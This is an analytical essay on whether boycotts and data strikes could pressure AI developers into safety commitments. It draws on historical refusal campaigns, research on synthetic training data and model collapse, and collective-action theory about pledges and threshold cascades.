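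Drug companies provide the best precedent for supplier conditions. Most lethal injections once used three drugs, beginning with an anaesthetic, usually sodium thiopental. The Independent traces the shortage of sodium thiopental to 2009, when an American manufacturer stopped making it. States looked for it abroad until campaigners against the death penalty stopped that supply too.

Over the next few years, companies that made the alternatives continued to supply hospitals but barred prisons from buying the drugs for executions. The Anchorage Daily News (2016) reported that more than 20 American and European companies had already done this, for moral or business reasons, when Pfizer joined them in May 2016. *Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions* (Dyer, 2016) reported that, with Pfizer's decision, all 25 companies approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make potential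 execution drugs had declared their opposition to this use.

Few suppliers achieve such a complete refusal. It was possible here because executions use tiny quantities of drugs that hospitals buy all the time, so the companies gave up almost no revenue and avoided a lot of bad publicity. A cloud company that refused OpenAI or Anthropic would lose one of its largest customers.

States that were refused execution drugs found substitutes. The Intercept (2016) reported that most states still carrying out executions already relied on anonymous compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order under much looser regulation. The Death Penalty Information Center notes that some states turned to illegal sources. Most states with the death penalty also made their suppliers' names secret, according to GBH (2016), which made it harder for campaigners to pressure the suppliers. Utah brought back the firing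 squad as a backup method.

The effects therefore varied a good deal. Scientific American's *Pfizer Ban on Lethal Drug Sales Complicates Executions in 20 States* predicted difficulties for the more than 20 states that used drug combinations, but little change in the handful that used a single drug. Ohio had already postponed all its executions until at least 2017 because it could not get the drugs.

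American executions fell from 52 in 2009 to 20 in 2016. There had been 98 in 1999, and the number was dropping long before drug companies refused to supply drugs for executions, so the resulting shortage explains only part of the fall. Executions also continued despite the refusal. In 2024 Alabama began using nitrogen gas, which requires none of these companies' drugs.

Bad publicity persuaded drug companies to stop supplying drugs for executions, since they had reputations to protect and little to lose by refusing. It had much less effect on the states, whose officials often supported the death penalty. The states changed their execution methods mainly because they ran short of drugs. Campaigners who cannot influence an AI developer directly might likewise put pressure on one of its suppliers, though they would need a supplier that could afford to refuse.

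Some executions with the substitute drugs also went badly. In Arizona in 2014, Joseph Wood took nearly two hours to die after officials gave him 15 doses of a newer drug combination. If the aim was to reduce suffering during the executions that still took place, withholding the better-regulated drugs may have made things worse, though opponents of the death penalty could reply that such cases strengthened the argument for abolition. Critics of refusing AI developers have a similar worry, that developers will turn to worse substitutes.

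### Physicists and missile defence, 1985–86

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), often called Star Wars. Two years later, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began collecting signatures for a pledge not to seek or accept SDI funding. They thought the shield would not work and would speed up the arms race.

The pledge spread quickly among physicists. By May 1986, 3,700 academics and 2,800 graduate students had signed it, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's 'star wars'* put the share of signatories in the country's 20 leading physics departments at nearly 60%. At Illinois, 53 of the 73 physicists had signed by September 1985.

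Those figures overstate how much of the necessary labour the physicists controlled. A programme official replied that only a small percentage of engineers had signed and that very little of the research was basic science. Some academics also wanted the money. According to Physics Today, the head of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of faculty had expressed some interest in contracts. The programme's research office had received about 3,000 inquiries from scientists by the spring of 1985.

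The organisers were also trying to withhold their reputations. In the pledge, which the American Physical Society reproduces, they warned that taking the money would "give legitimacy to this program" when prestigious institutions were being courted to win support for it in Congress. John Kogut, one of the organisers, hoped that slowing the programme would give Congress time to reconsider it.

Congress did give the programme less than Reagan asked for, as the Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-08* shows:

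| Budget year | Requested ($ billion) | Approved ($ billion) | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 22% |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 24% |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 33% |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 31% |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 18% |
| 1990 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 13% |

Congress cut the 1985 budget request by more than a fifth before the pledge existed. The cuts deepened to about a third after the pledge spread, which is consistent with the pledge having some influence. But spending rose every year until 1990, and the cuts became smaller after 1988.

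Congress had other reasons to be sceptical. Scribner, writing more than four years after Reagan's speech, pointed to critical technical studies and to anger over the administration's reinterpretation of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Physicists could produce such studies without refusing any money. Congress would probably have cut the programme even without the pledge, though perhaps by less. The pledge's publicity probably mattered more than the lost labour.

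The pledge had a clearer effect on universities. Physics Today reported that after the campaign at Cornell, the university required researchers applying for the programme's money to state in writing that Cornell did not allow classified research, and to say that sponsors could not use its name in publicity. The American Mathematical Society later voted to lend the programme no support, with 57% in favour, according to Shulman's *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military*. These gains were modest, but they protected the reputations that the physicists wanted to withhold from the programme.

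The physicists' views were also more mixed than the pledge suggests. In a survey of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society, 62% opposed deploying the system and 23% supported it, yet 77% favoured basic laboratory research on it. Many physicists who opposed deployment therefore supported the kind of work that the signatories refused to do. A safety boycott might face the same problem, because many people who fear dangerous AI systems want more research on how those systems work.

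### The boycott of KAIST, 2018

In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean university, opened a centre for military AI research with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Fortune (2018) described local reports that the centre would create software for missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, had been asking KAIST about its plans since early March, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over 'killer robot' fears*.

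In early April, Walsh and more than 50 other AI researchers from 30 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, announced a boycott of KAIST. They would not visit it, host its visitors or contribute to its research (Future of Life Institute, 2018). In their *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018), they promised to end the boycott once Shin assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

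Shin replied almost immediately that KAIST did not intend to develop such weapons and would not research them. Walsh said the reply left some questions unanswered, but he and the other signatories soon accepted the assurance and called off the boycott (Times Higher Education, *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off*).

This is the fastest success of the seven, and the group behind it was by far the smallest. The signatories were a tiny fraction of the world's AI researchers, and KAIST could have found other people to work with. The boycott ended before KAIST could have missed many visits or joint projects, so KAIST must have been responding mainly to the threat to its reputation.

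The assurance probably also required little of KAIST. If it was telling the truth, it had never planned to build the weapons. The centre stayed open, and the signatories had not asked for inspections. IFLScience reported that Walsh still doubted whether people could keep meaningful control of an autonomous submarine during a mission. The boycott won a public promise that KAIST had not given Walsh in private, but there is no good evidence that it changed what the centre did.

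Still, the organisers were right to ask privately first, to make a demand that the president could meet on his own authority, and to say exactly what would end the boycott. The mathematicians who boycotted OpenAI in October 2026 named no such condition. The KAIST demand would have been better if it had included an accountability commitment, such as an annual outside review of the centre's projects. KAIST could easily have agreed to this if it was being honest, but would have had more trouble agreeing if it was not.

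### Google employees and Project Maven, 2018

The Project Maven protest began the same spring, when Google employees learned that the company was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that about 4,000 signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They asked him to cancel the contract and adopt an enforceable policy that Google would never build "warfare technology" (quoted in Software Ethics Casebook).

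Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees, so under 5% signed. Far fewer refused to work. The Intercept (2018) counted nearly a dozen resignations, while *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported dozens. But according to a press report quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, many of Google's leading AI researchers shared the signatories' concerns. These researchers were much harder to replace than most employees.

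Google started to give way before the resignations became public. Fortune (2018) reported that in April Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company was drafting ethical principles and would take on no more work like Maven until it had them. On 1 June she announced that Google would not renew the Maven contract when it ended in March 2019. Google published the principles six days later, promising not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

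The employees therefore got most of what they asked for, although Google finished the contract and did not rule out other military work. Google might have written some AI principles anyway, but it seems unlikely to have given up Maven. A defence official had described the project as a way into further Pentagon business, so Google was giving up more than a single small contract.

It is hard to say whether lost labour or publicity persuaded Google. A dozen resignations could not have hurt a company of its size, but managers did not know how many researchers would follow, and every week of press coverage made others more likely to leave or turn down a job. The publicity and the fear of losing staff therefore probably worked together.

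The protest did little to limit military AI. The Intercept (2019) noted that other technology giants had wanted the contract, and the Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, including Palantir. The weapons pledge outlasted the protest, but Google removed it in February 2025, Fortune (2026) reports.

### What the cases have in common

In both disputes that led to binding contracts with substantial terms, unions withheld labour that the companies could not replace in time. The musicians' and Hollywood unions had nearly everyone they needed, and they could discipline members who kept working. Their members also stood to gain from the terms, which gave them a personal reason to hold out.

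High participation was not enough when substitutes were available. ASCAP controlled nearly all popular songs and still lost to the radio networks. Every approved drug company refused to supply drugs for executions, but several states continued to carry them out. A developer facing a data strike or a collective would probably behave more like the radio networks than the record companies, because it can keep improving its substitutes during the dispute.

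Small groups can sometimes win promises about conduct through publicity. The KAIST signatories and the Google employees had little power to stop anyone's work, but they asked for promises that their targets could make without losing much and might be embarrassed to refuse. This fits the bargaining model, but it makes these successes weak evidence that a developer would accept an expensive commitment, such as delaying a profitable model for six months.

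No group in these cases used strong leverage to win a demanding commitment that mainly benefited others. The unions had strong leverage but used it for their members. The physicists wanted to protect the public but could not stop the programme. The drug companies came closest, because they withheld something important for partly moral reasons, but they sacrificed little. People who want safety commitments from a frontier developer would be attempting something harder than any of these groups achieved.

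Seven cases cannot establish a general rule, especially when they differ so much in period, law and target. They are also among the better-known refusals, and attempts that collapsed early leave fewer records, so refusal probably fails more often than this group suggests. The only cases about the dangers of a technology involve weapons, and those protesters mostly objected to the intended use. AI safety also covers harm that nobody intends, which may be harder to explain to the public and to write into a demand.

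| Case | What the refusers withheld, and how many took part | Substitutes | Main demand | What they won | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCAP, 1941 | The songs of nearly all American songwriters | BMI's catalogue, songs out of copyright, neglected styles | Much higher radio fees | Lower income than before | The dispute lasted ten months; BMI became a permanent rival |
| Musicians, 1942–44 | Recording work by nearly all leading bands | Old and unreleased recordings, singers with choirs | Payment for work lost to records | A royalty fund for free concerts | A new law ended the union-run fund after 1947; an independent one replaced it |
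| Physicists, 1985–86 | Research and reputation; nearly 60% of academics in 20 top physics departments, but few engineers | Engineers and other scientists | An end to support for SDI | University rules on secrecy and publicity; perhaps deeper budget cuts | Cuts shrank after 1988 |
| Execution drugs, to 2016 | Drugs; all 25 FDA-approved makers by 2016 | Compounding pharmacies, illegal imports, other methods | No use of their drugs in executions | Shortages and delays | States adapted, and executions continued |
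| KAIST, 2018 | Visits and collaboration; just over 50 researchers | Other researchers | No autonomous weapons without meaningful human control | A public assurance | The boycott ended within days; the promise had no end date and no inspection |
| Google, 2018 | Mostly a petition by under 5% of staff, with a few resignations | Other staff for Google; other contractors for the Pentagon | An end to Maven and a ban on warfare technology | Non-renewal and a pledge on weapons | The pledge lasted until February 2025 |
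| Hollywood, 2023 | Labour; nearly all unionised film and television writers, then actors | Old films, unscripted and foreign programmes | Better pay and limits on AI | Contract terms on AI scripts and digital replicas | The writers' contract ran until May 2026 |

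## Whether synthetic data can replace withheld data

The radio networks could reject ASCAP's price in 1941 because they had spent more than a year building a replacement for its songs. AI developers are building replacements for human text on a far larger scale. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for Arcee's Trinity models, nearly six times the amount of text used to train Chinchilla in 2022. If such text is as good as what contributors withhold, then S is close to V in the bargaining model and contributors gain almost nothing from a data strike.

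### How developers make substitutes

About 6.5 trillion of the Trinity tokens come from web pages that a model rewrote. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of doing this, in which a model either rewrites pages from Common Crawl in clear prose like Wikipedia's or turns them into questions and answers. The new version keeps roughly the same content but changes the wording, so a developer can get more training out of a limited supply of pages. Rewriting doesn't need a powerful model, as Kang and colleagues found that models with more than about 8 billion parameters did not necessarily write better training data. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares different instructions, models and source texts, and uses the best combination to produce a collection of 486 billion tokens.

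A model can also write new text from a short prompt. Kang and colleagues had one write textbook chapters on topics suggested by random keywords. The main difficulty is repetition, because a model tends to give similar answers to the same request. To reduce repetition when generating programming problems, the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence varied the prompts (*K2-Horizon*, 2026). Each prompt combined one of 1,304 programming concepts, a piece of real code, and random settings such as difficulty and subject. This produced 259 million problems. Some repetition remained, as the model ended 73% of the problems by wishing the reader good luck, and the team deleted those endings.

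Many developers train their models on a stronger model's outputs. The K2 Team used Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which anyone can download, to write solutions to about 250 million maths problems. The developers of A.X K2, a Korean model, also used stronger open models, according to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). But according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), small models trained on a larger model's outputs often fail on rare facts.

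A program can check the answers to some problems. A developer has its model attempt a coding problem many times, runs each attempt against a set of tests, and trains the model to favour the attempts that pass. The model can learn from this without anyone showing it a solution. The K2 Team automatically checked responses to instructions such as a word limit, and kept 8.6 million documents. But it left most of its maths and programming solutions unchecked, arguing that a long solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid reasoning.

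Developers can also pay people, through intermediaries such as Mercor, to write replacements for withheld data. At $170 an hour, the top advertised rate for a condensed matter physicist, 100,000 hours of work would cost $17 million, which a frontier developer can easily afford. But paid experts can also refuse to work, so hiring them shifts the leverage to them rather than removing it.

### Models trained on openly licensed text

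Anyone can freely use text whose copyright has expired or whose owners have released it under an open licence. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including court decisions, patents, old books, scientific papers, computer code and transcripts of over a million videos. They left out text written by AI models, because it is unclear whether a model trained on unlicensed work can produce openly licensed text.

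They then trained two models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The model trained on 1 trillion tokens beat earlier models of the same size and training budget, such as Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests. It did especially well at coding, but it did worse on tests of everyday common sense, probably because the collection contains few personal blogs, hobby sites or sports pages.

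There is too little openly licensed text to train a model of today's size on it alone. For the 2-trillion-token run, Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which is about the same size but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests. A developer that lost every unlicensed page could therefore still build a model similar to the open models of 2023, and probably a better one if it added synthetic data. So S cannot fall below a certain level, however many publishers join a strike.

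### The dispute over model collapse

The best-known reason to doubt that synthetic data can replace withheld data is model collapse, in which models get worse as each generation is trained on the output of the last. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found that models first lose information about rare cases and later produce text that bears little resemblance to the original data.

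Researchers trained a small language model, with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. For each block of 64 tokens, the model then predicted the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, and so on. When they kept none of the original text, the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 20 to 28. When they also trained each generation on a random 10% of the original text, the models got only slightly worse.

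Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They trained models with up to 125 million parameters on a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, each generation predicted the original stories less well, but when the new stories were added to the old ones, later generations did as well as the first or better. The growth of the collection doesn't fully explain this, because models trained on an entirely synthetic collection that grew at the same rate still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping original data, whether or not people wrote it.

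Keeping the original data matters because rare material can otherwise disappear. Suppose a collection has 100 documents, one of them about a rare disease, and a model produces 100 new documents by copying ones picked at random, with repeats allowed. The chance that it never picks the rare one is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the new documents replace the old ones, later models can't recover a lost document, and the chance that the rare one is gone rises to about 53% after two generations and over 80% after ten. If the new documents are added to the old ones, the rare document stays in the collection and later models can still copy it.

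Keeping the old documents also limits how far the disease's share of the collection can drift. The second batch of 100 makes up half of the collection, the third makes up a third, and so on. The random variation that each batch adds is proportional to the square of its share, and

1/2² + 1/3² + 1/4² + … ≈ 0.645.

The variation caused by each batch the model adds sums to less than the variation from replacing the whole collection once, no matter how many batches it adds. Gerstgrasser and colleagues used a similar sum to prove that, in a simple statistical model, the error stays below a fixed limit if data accumulates. The error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation's data replaces the previous generation's.

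A data strike is much closer to the experiment in which the old data stays, since strikers can't make a developer delete what it has. But even when the old data was kept, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models generating images of faces still got slowly worse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on a growing pile of synthetic data can do worse than one trained only on real data. According to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), adding new real data in each round prevents collapse, and a strike would cut off that supply. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that a training set must contain a high enough proportion of real data.

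*Context Collapse* (2026) summarises the most pessimistic result, a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Developers now use far more than that and their models keep improving, so the proof is a poor guide to the effects of carefully chosen and filtered synthetic text.

### Mixing ratios and scale

Both 2024 experiments used tiny models and are now mainly of historical interest. Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. With large datasets, a mixture of one third rewritten text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rewritten text alone was no faster than web text, and synthetic textbooks alone were clearly worse. The best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%.

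They also found mixed evidence of collapse after a single round of training on synthetic data. Rewritten text caused no deterioration, but mixtures containing generated textbooks produced some of the patterns the theory of collapse predicts. That makes sense, because a textbook chapter generated from a few keywords contains only information already in the model, without the human-written source that a rewritten page draws on.

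Developers of open models have since trained on well over 30% synthetic data. The K2 Team used about 10 trillion synthetic tokens in a corpus of 22 trillion. K2-Horizon's largest model is competitive with other strong open models, although it trails them in expert-level scientific reasoning. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus of 19.7 trillion tokens, of which 4.5 trillion were synthetic. The synthetic share reached 64% in the later phases of training, partly because good Korean text is scarce.

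For *It's All Training* (2026), researchers at the French company Pleias and several universities trained small models entirely on synthetic text, most of it based on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Their best models came within 4.7 points of Alibaba's similarly small Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice tests and within 0.7 points on open-ended ones, though Qwen was trained on at least 80 times as many tokens. But their models did much worse on tests of broad web knowledge, which the researchers attribute to the narrow range of sources.

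Ordinary web text seems to matter more as models get bigger. Kang and colleagues found that larger models did better with a smaller share of synthetic text. The K2 Team found that maths problems and sample conversations helped small models quickly but then stopped helping, while web text became more useful. The team compared three mixtures and predicted that the one that worked best for a model with 1.5 billion parameters would be the worst at 32 billion. However, it predicted a gap of only about two points between the best and worst mixtures at that size, on an average of several tests, so a developer would lose little by choosing the wrong one.

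### What frontier developers disclose

The largest companies publish much less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act public summary of training content* puts the model's training text at more than 10 trillion tokens and lists synthetic data alongside public data, data from partners and human-generated text. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the same figure and also lists synthetic text. Neither company states what share is synthetic.

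The EU AI Act obliges developers to publish summaries of their training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the form for these summaries covers synthetic data but also protects trade secrets. Developers must say whether they used synthetic data but not how much, and nobody audits their answers, as Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group, has found 80 summaries. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* gives GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and Claude Opus 5's a C, while those for two of Pleias's small models get an A+. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* page notes that Anthropic doesn't list the models it uses to generate synthetic data.

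This secrecy makes bargaining harder. A group of publishers can't estimate how much a developer would lose without its text if the group doesn't know how much of that text the developer still uses. The developer does know, so it can reject a demand it would be willing to accept and see whether the publishers give up.

### When human text runs out

Epoch AI's researchers have tried to predict when developers will run out of public text. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) predicted that they would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) revised this to between 2026 and 2032. It estimated the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which is 12% of the central estimate, but the comparison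 is rough because the estimate allows for training on the same text more than once.

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) argues that data rather than computing power now limits pre-training at the frontier. If so, text that developers haven't yet used, such as private archives, should become more valuable to them. But a developer that runs out of new public text still has everything it collected before, and the shortage gives it a stronger reason to invest in synthetic data.

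### Which data is hardest to replace

The table runs from the easiest data to replace to the hardest. The order of the middle rows is a matter of judgement.

| Kind of data | Main substitutes | What the substitutes lack |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code | Generated problems, often with answers a program can check | Very little |
| General prose | Old web archives, rewritten pages, openly licensed text | Some everyday and local knowledge |
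| Human preferences | Past ratings, other models' judgements | Tastes that are new or unusual |
| Private professional records | Public textbooks and cases, paid experts | What happened in real, unpublished cases |
| Current news | Other news outlets, official announcements | Events that no available source has reported |
| Trusted evaluation data | Tests the developer writes itself | Independence from the developer |

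The evidence is strongest for mathematics and code. After learning largely from unchecked synthetic solutions, K2-Horizon's largest model scored 92.5% on a 2026 school mathematics competition before its final stage of training. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) finds that synthetic code usefully complements real code, especially for smaller models. Where real code is still needed, the Comma models' success at coding suggests that openly licensed code would be enough for many purposes.

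Crawler opt-outs had only a small effect on Fan and colleagues' models, which suggests that general prose is also easy to replace. The exceptions are the everyday subjects on which the Comma models were weak. Writing about hobbies and local life may supply something that official documents and scientific papers don't, but so many people produce it that a strike would be very hard to organise.

There is less evidence about human preferences. Anthropic's *Model training notice* says that human reviewers still rate its models' answers for qualities such as helpfulness and safety, which suggests that Anthropic finds their judgements worth paying for. The K2 Team, however, trained its models partly with simulated users and automatic scoring. A model trained on millions of past ratings can probably predict what most people would like, so raters would have most leverage on questions where opinion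 is changing or models predict badly.

Private professional records are harder to replace because a model can't work out what happened to a particular patient or client. It can still learn some of the reasoning professionals use. *LegalOne* (2026) notes that legal documents often leave part of their reasoning unstated. Its developers had a model write out the missing steps, starting from legal textbooks, commentaries and academic papers. This method could teach a model to argue like a lawyer, but not how thousands of confidential disputes were settled. The medical losses that Fan and colleagues found also suggest that professional data is hard to replace, although the sites involved were public.

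No model can generate facts about events that happened after its training data ends. The Korean model Motif 3 was trained on data that included material collected up to March 2026, which *Motif 3* (2026) gives as the model's knowledge cutoff. The model would need a newer source to answer a question about events in April. A single newspaper still has little leverage, because several others usually report the same events, but the industry as a whole would have a lot if all newspapers could withhold their reporting together.

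Trusted evaluation data is the hardest to replace because its value depends on who made it. The K2 Team's experience shows why a developer can't simply have a model do the marking. In the team's dialogues, one copy of GPT-OSS solved maths problems while another, which had the answers, acted as the teacher. When the team told the teacher to put in less effort, the dialogues became longer. The team hasn't checked whether the student was making real mistakes or the teacher was failing to recognise correct answers. A hospital deciding whether to trust a medical model would want better evidence, from someone who doesn't profit from the result. Mathematics is an exception because anyone can run a proof checker.

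### Why past data weakens a strike

Contributors can refuse to supply new text, but they usually can't withdraw what they have already supplied. The K2 Team built its corpus on a collection it had made for an earlier model, with sources that include Stack Exchange, the network to which Stack Overflow belongs. It then publicly released 21.6 terabytes of training data. A programmer who deletes an answer today can't remove it from copies others have downloaded. Even a court order against one developer wouldn't remove the copies held by others.

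Existing models make old data even more useful. Qwen3 and GPT-OSS were trained on text that people wrote, and the K2 Team used them to produce more than a trillion tokens of maths solutions. A publisher that blocks the K2 Team's crawler can't stop the team from benefiting from articles those models were trained on years ago. The Pleias researchers turned about 80 million tokens of source text, along with some templates, into almost 80 billion tokens of training data. They also relied on models from Google and Alibaba, so even their "fully synthetic" corpus draws heavily on web text that was used without asking the people who wrote it.

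A strike would take effect slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that the world's stock of usable text grows by 5% a year and everyone stops supplying new text to AI developers. A developer would have 4.8% less text after one year than it would have had without the strike, and 22% less after five. In the Chinchilla example, losing a random 30% of the text made the model's predictions less than 1% worse. A total five-year strike would therefore do less damage to the model's general ability than that loss, although the model would know nothing about the events of those five years.

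### Whether contributors' leverage is temporary

If synthetic data keeps improving, contributors have a reason to withhold their data soon, while developers still need it. That reason no longer applies to most mathematicians and programmers, because developers can already replace their published work. It is also weak for people who write general prose, because they never had much leverage.

Some evidence suggests that human text is becoming more valuable. Web text helped larger models more than smaller ones, and Shumailov and colleagues expected records of genuine human interaction to gain value as AI-generated text spread across the web. But a developer can get much of that value from text it already has. A web archive from before ChatGPT is especially useful because people wrote nearly all of it. A strike's leverage depends on the value of next year's text, which may stay low even if human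 text in general becomes more valuable.

News publishers should keep their leverage longer than other suppliers of training data, and that leverage grows during a strike as a model's knowledge becomes more outdated. Professionals with private records may lose their leverage in another way. If hospitals and law firms adopt AI systems under contracts that let the developer learn from their use, the developer will get the records from these customers, and only the managers who sign the contracts will be able to refuse.

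The leverage that Vincent expects experts to gain from judging models' answers may not last. As models improve, there may eventually be subjects in which nobody can write a question that a model gets wrong or explain what is wrong with its answer. Independent testers could still keep some leverage, because regulators and customers would want someone other than the developer to vouch for a model, even if the developer could write harder questions itself.

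## Whether the people who refuse can act together

News publishers and independent testers may keep their leverage as synthetic data improves, but most can use it only as a group. A developer that loses one newspaper can license another, so p in the bargaining model depends on whether people who hardly know each other will all turn down money at the same time.

### Why large groups undersupply shared benefits

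The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation of why groups find it hard to act together in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When everyone in a group gets a benefit whether or not they helped to provide it, each member has a reason to let the others provide it. In a larger group, each member's share of the benefit is usually smaller and nobody notices one missing contribution. Large groups therefore tend to produce too little of what all their members want.

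Olson allowed for exceptions. One member may gain enough from the shared benefit to provide it alone. An organisation can also offer its members something outsiders don't get, such as legal advice from a union, and use their contributions to pursue the shared aim.

A licence fee can work as that kind of reward because a collective can pay it only to members, whereas nobody can limit the benefits of a safer model to members.

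Suppose a thousand publishers can each sell a licence to a developer for $50,000. If at least 600 of them refuse, the developer will make a safety commitment worth $80,000 to each of the thousand. As a group, they should refuse, since 600 publishers would give up $30 million in total for a commitment worth $80 million to all thousand.

But one publisher's refusal changes the outcome only if exactly 599 others refuse. If the publisher puts the chance of that at 1%, it can expect to gain 0.01 × $80,000 = $800 by refusing, which costs $50,000. The chance would have to be 62.5% for it to break even. Even if each of the others independently had a 60% chance of refusing, the chance of exactly 599 refusals would be only about 2.6%.

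If the developer instead offers a fee of $80,000, payable only to publishers that refused, a refuser collects it whenever the refusal succeeds, even if it would have succeeded without that publisher. A publisher should therefore join if it thinks success is more than 62.5% likely. Confidence that others will refuse makes a publisher more willing to join when the aim is a fee, but less willing when the aim is safety.

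The example also probably overstates how much a publisher would gain from a safer model. Billions of people would share the benefit, so the publisher's own part is likely worth far less than $80,000.

People cooperate more than Olson's argument suggests. The economist John Ledyard's 1995 survey of laboratory experiments found that people typically put 40% to 60% of their money into a common fund at first, although a purely selfish player would put in nothing. But the sums were small, and people gave less as the game was repeated. Conscience may be enough for a professor to turn down a seat on an advisory board, but it is less likely to be enough for a struggling newspaper offered $50,000 every year.

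### Pledges that bind only when enough people sign

An assurance contract removes one reason to hold back. Publishers sign a promise to refuse, but it binds them only once 600 have signed. If the organisers fall short, everyone is free to sell. A publisher deciding whether to sign would end up with:

| Number of others who sign | If it signs | If it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 599 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
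| Exactly 599 | $80,000 | $50,000 |
| 600 or more | $80,000 | $130,000 |

Signers no longer risk losing $50,000 each if the refusal fails. If the contract takes effect, each signer gains $30,000 compared with selling its licence and getting no commitment. But publishers that stay out end up with more, $130,000 each in total, because they sell their licences and also benefit from the commitment.

A publisher that signs gains $30,000 if it is the 600th signer and loses $50,000 if its signature is surplus, so signing pays only if the first case is at least 1.67 times as likely as the second. Requiring all thousand publishers to sign would solve this by making every signature decisive, but it would also let any one of them block the agreement.

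In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed paying the people who sign a contract if it fails. A publisher that sees a 98% chance of failure, a 1% chance that its signature will be decisive and a 1% chance that it will be surplus would lose $200 on average by signing. If a foundation promised each signer $1,000 if the contract failed, the publisher would gain $780 on average. The foundation would risk at most $599,000. But the bonus becomes less useful as success becomes more likely, because a publisher that expects 700 others to sign has little chance of collecting it.

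Once the contract binds the signers, each could still earn $50,000 by selling secretly, so it would need a larger penalty and someone to check for hidden sales. A public pledge like the mathematicians' relies on reputation instead, and it binds each person from the day they sign, however few others join.

### How refusals spread

People often decide whether to join a collective action by looking at how many others already have. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Imagine 100 researchers at a developer. One will refuse a project alone, another will refuse once one colleague has, another once two have, and so on. If they can all see what the others do, the refusal spreads to all 100. But if the researcher who needed one colleague to refuse first needs two instead, only the first one refuses.

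The two groups hold almost identical opinions, so a survey would not reveal which one would strike. This is another reason not to treat the number of signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* as a forecast of how many employees would refuse to work.

OpenAI's staff letter of November 2023 looks like a successful cascade, in which each signature encouraged others to sign. It had about 500 signatures when it became public and more than 700 within about a day. But Microsoft's job offer meant staff could refuse to work for OpenAI without losing a salary, so everyone needed less encouragement from others to sign.

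A developer can stop a refusal from spreading by dismissing or promoting the few people willing to go first. Organisers can protect them by collecting signatures privately and publishing the names only once several hundred people have signed. A secret ballot, like the one DeepMind's organisers are seeking, gives similar protection.

### Breaking a coalition with side deals

A developer can also pay publishers to stop refusing. Suppose 650 of the thousand publishers are refusing and the refusal needs 600 to work. The developer then has to win over 51. Each would do better with $100,000 than with the $80,000 commitment, so the developer could end the refusal for $5.1 million. Even $60,000 might be enough if the developer offered it to 60 publishers and each expected the others to accept, because a publisher that held out alone would get neither the commitment nor the larger payment. A short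 deadline would make it harder for them to consult each other.

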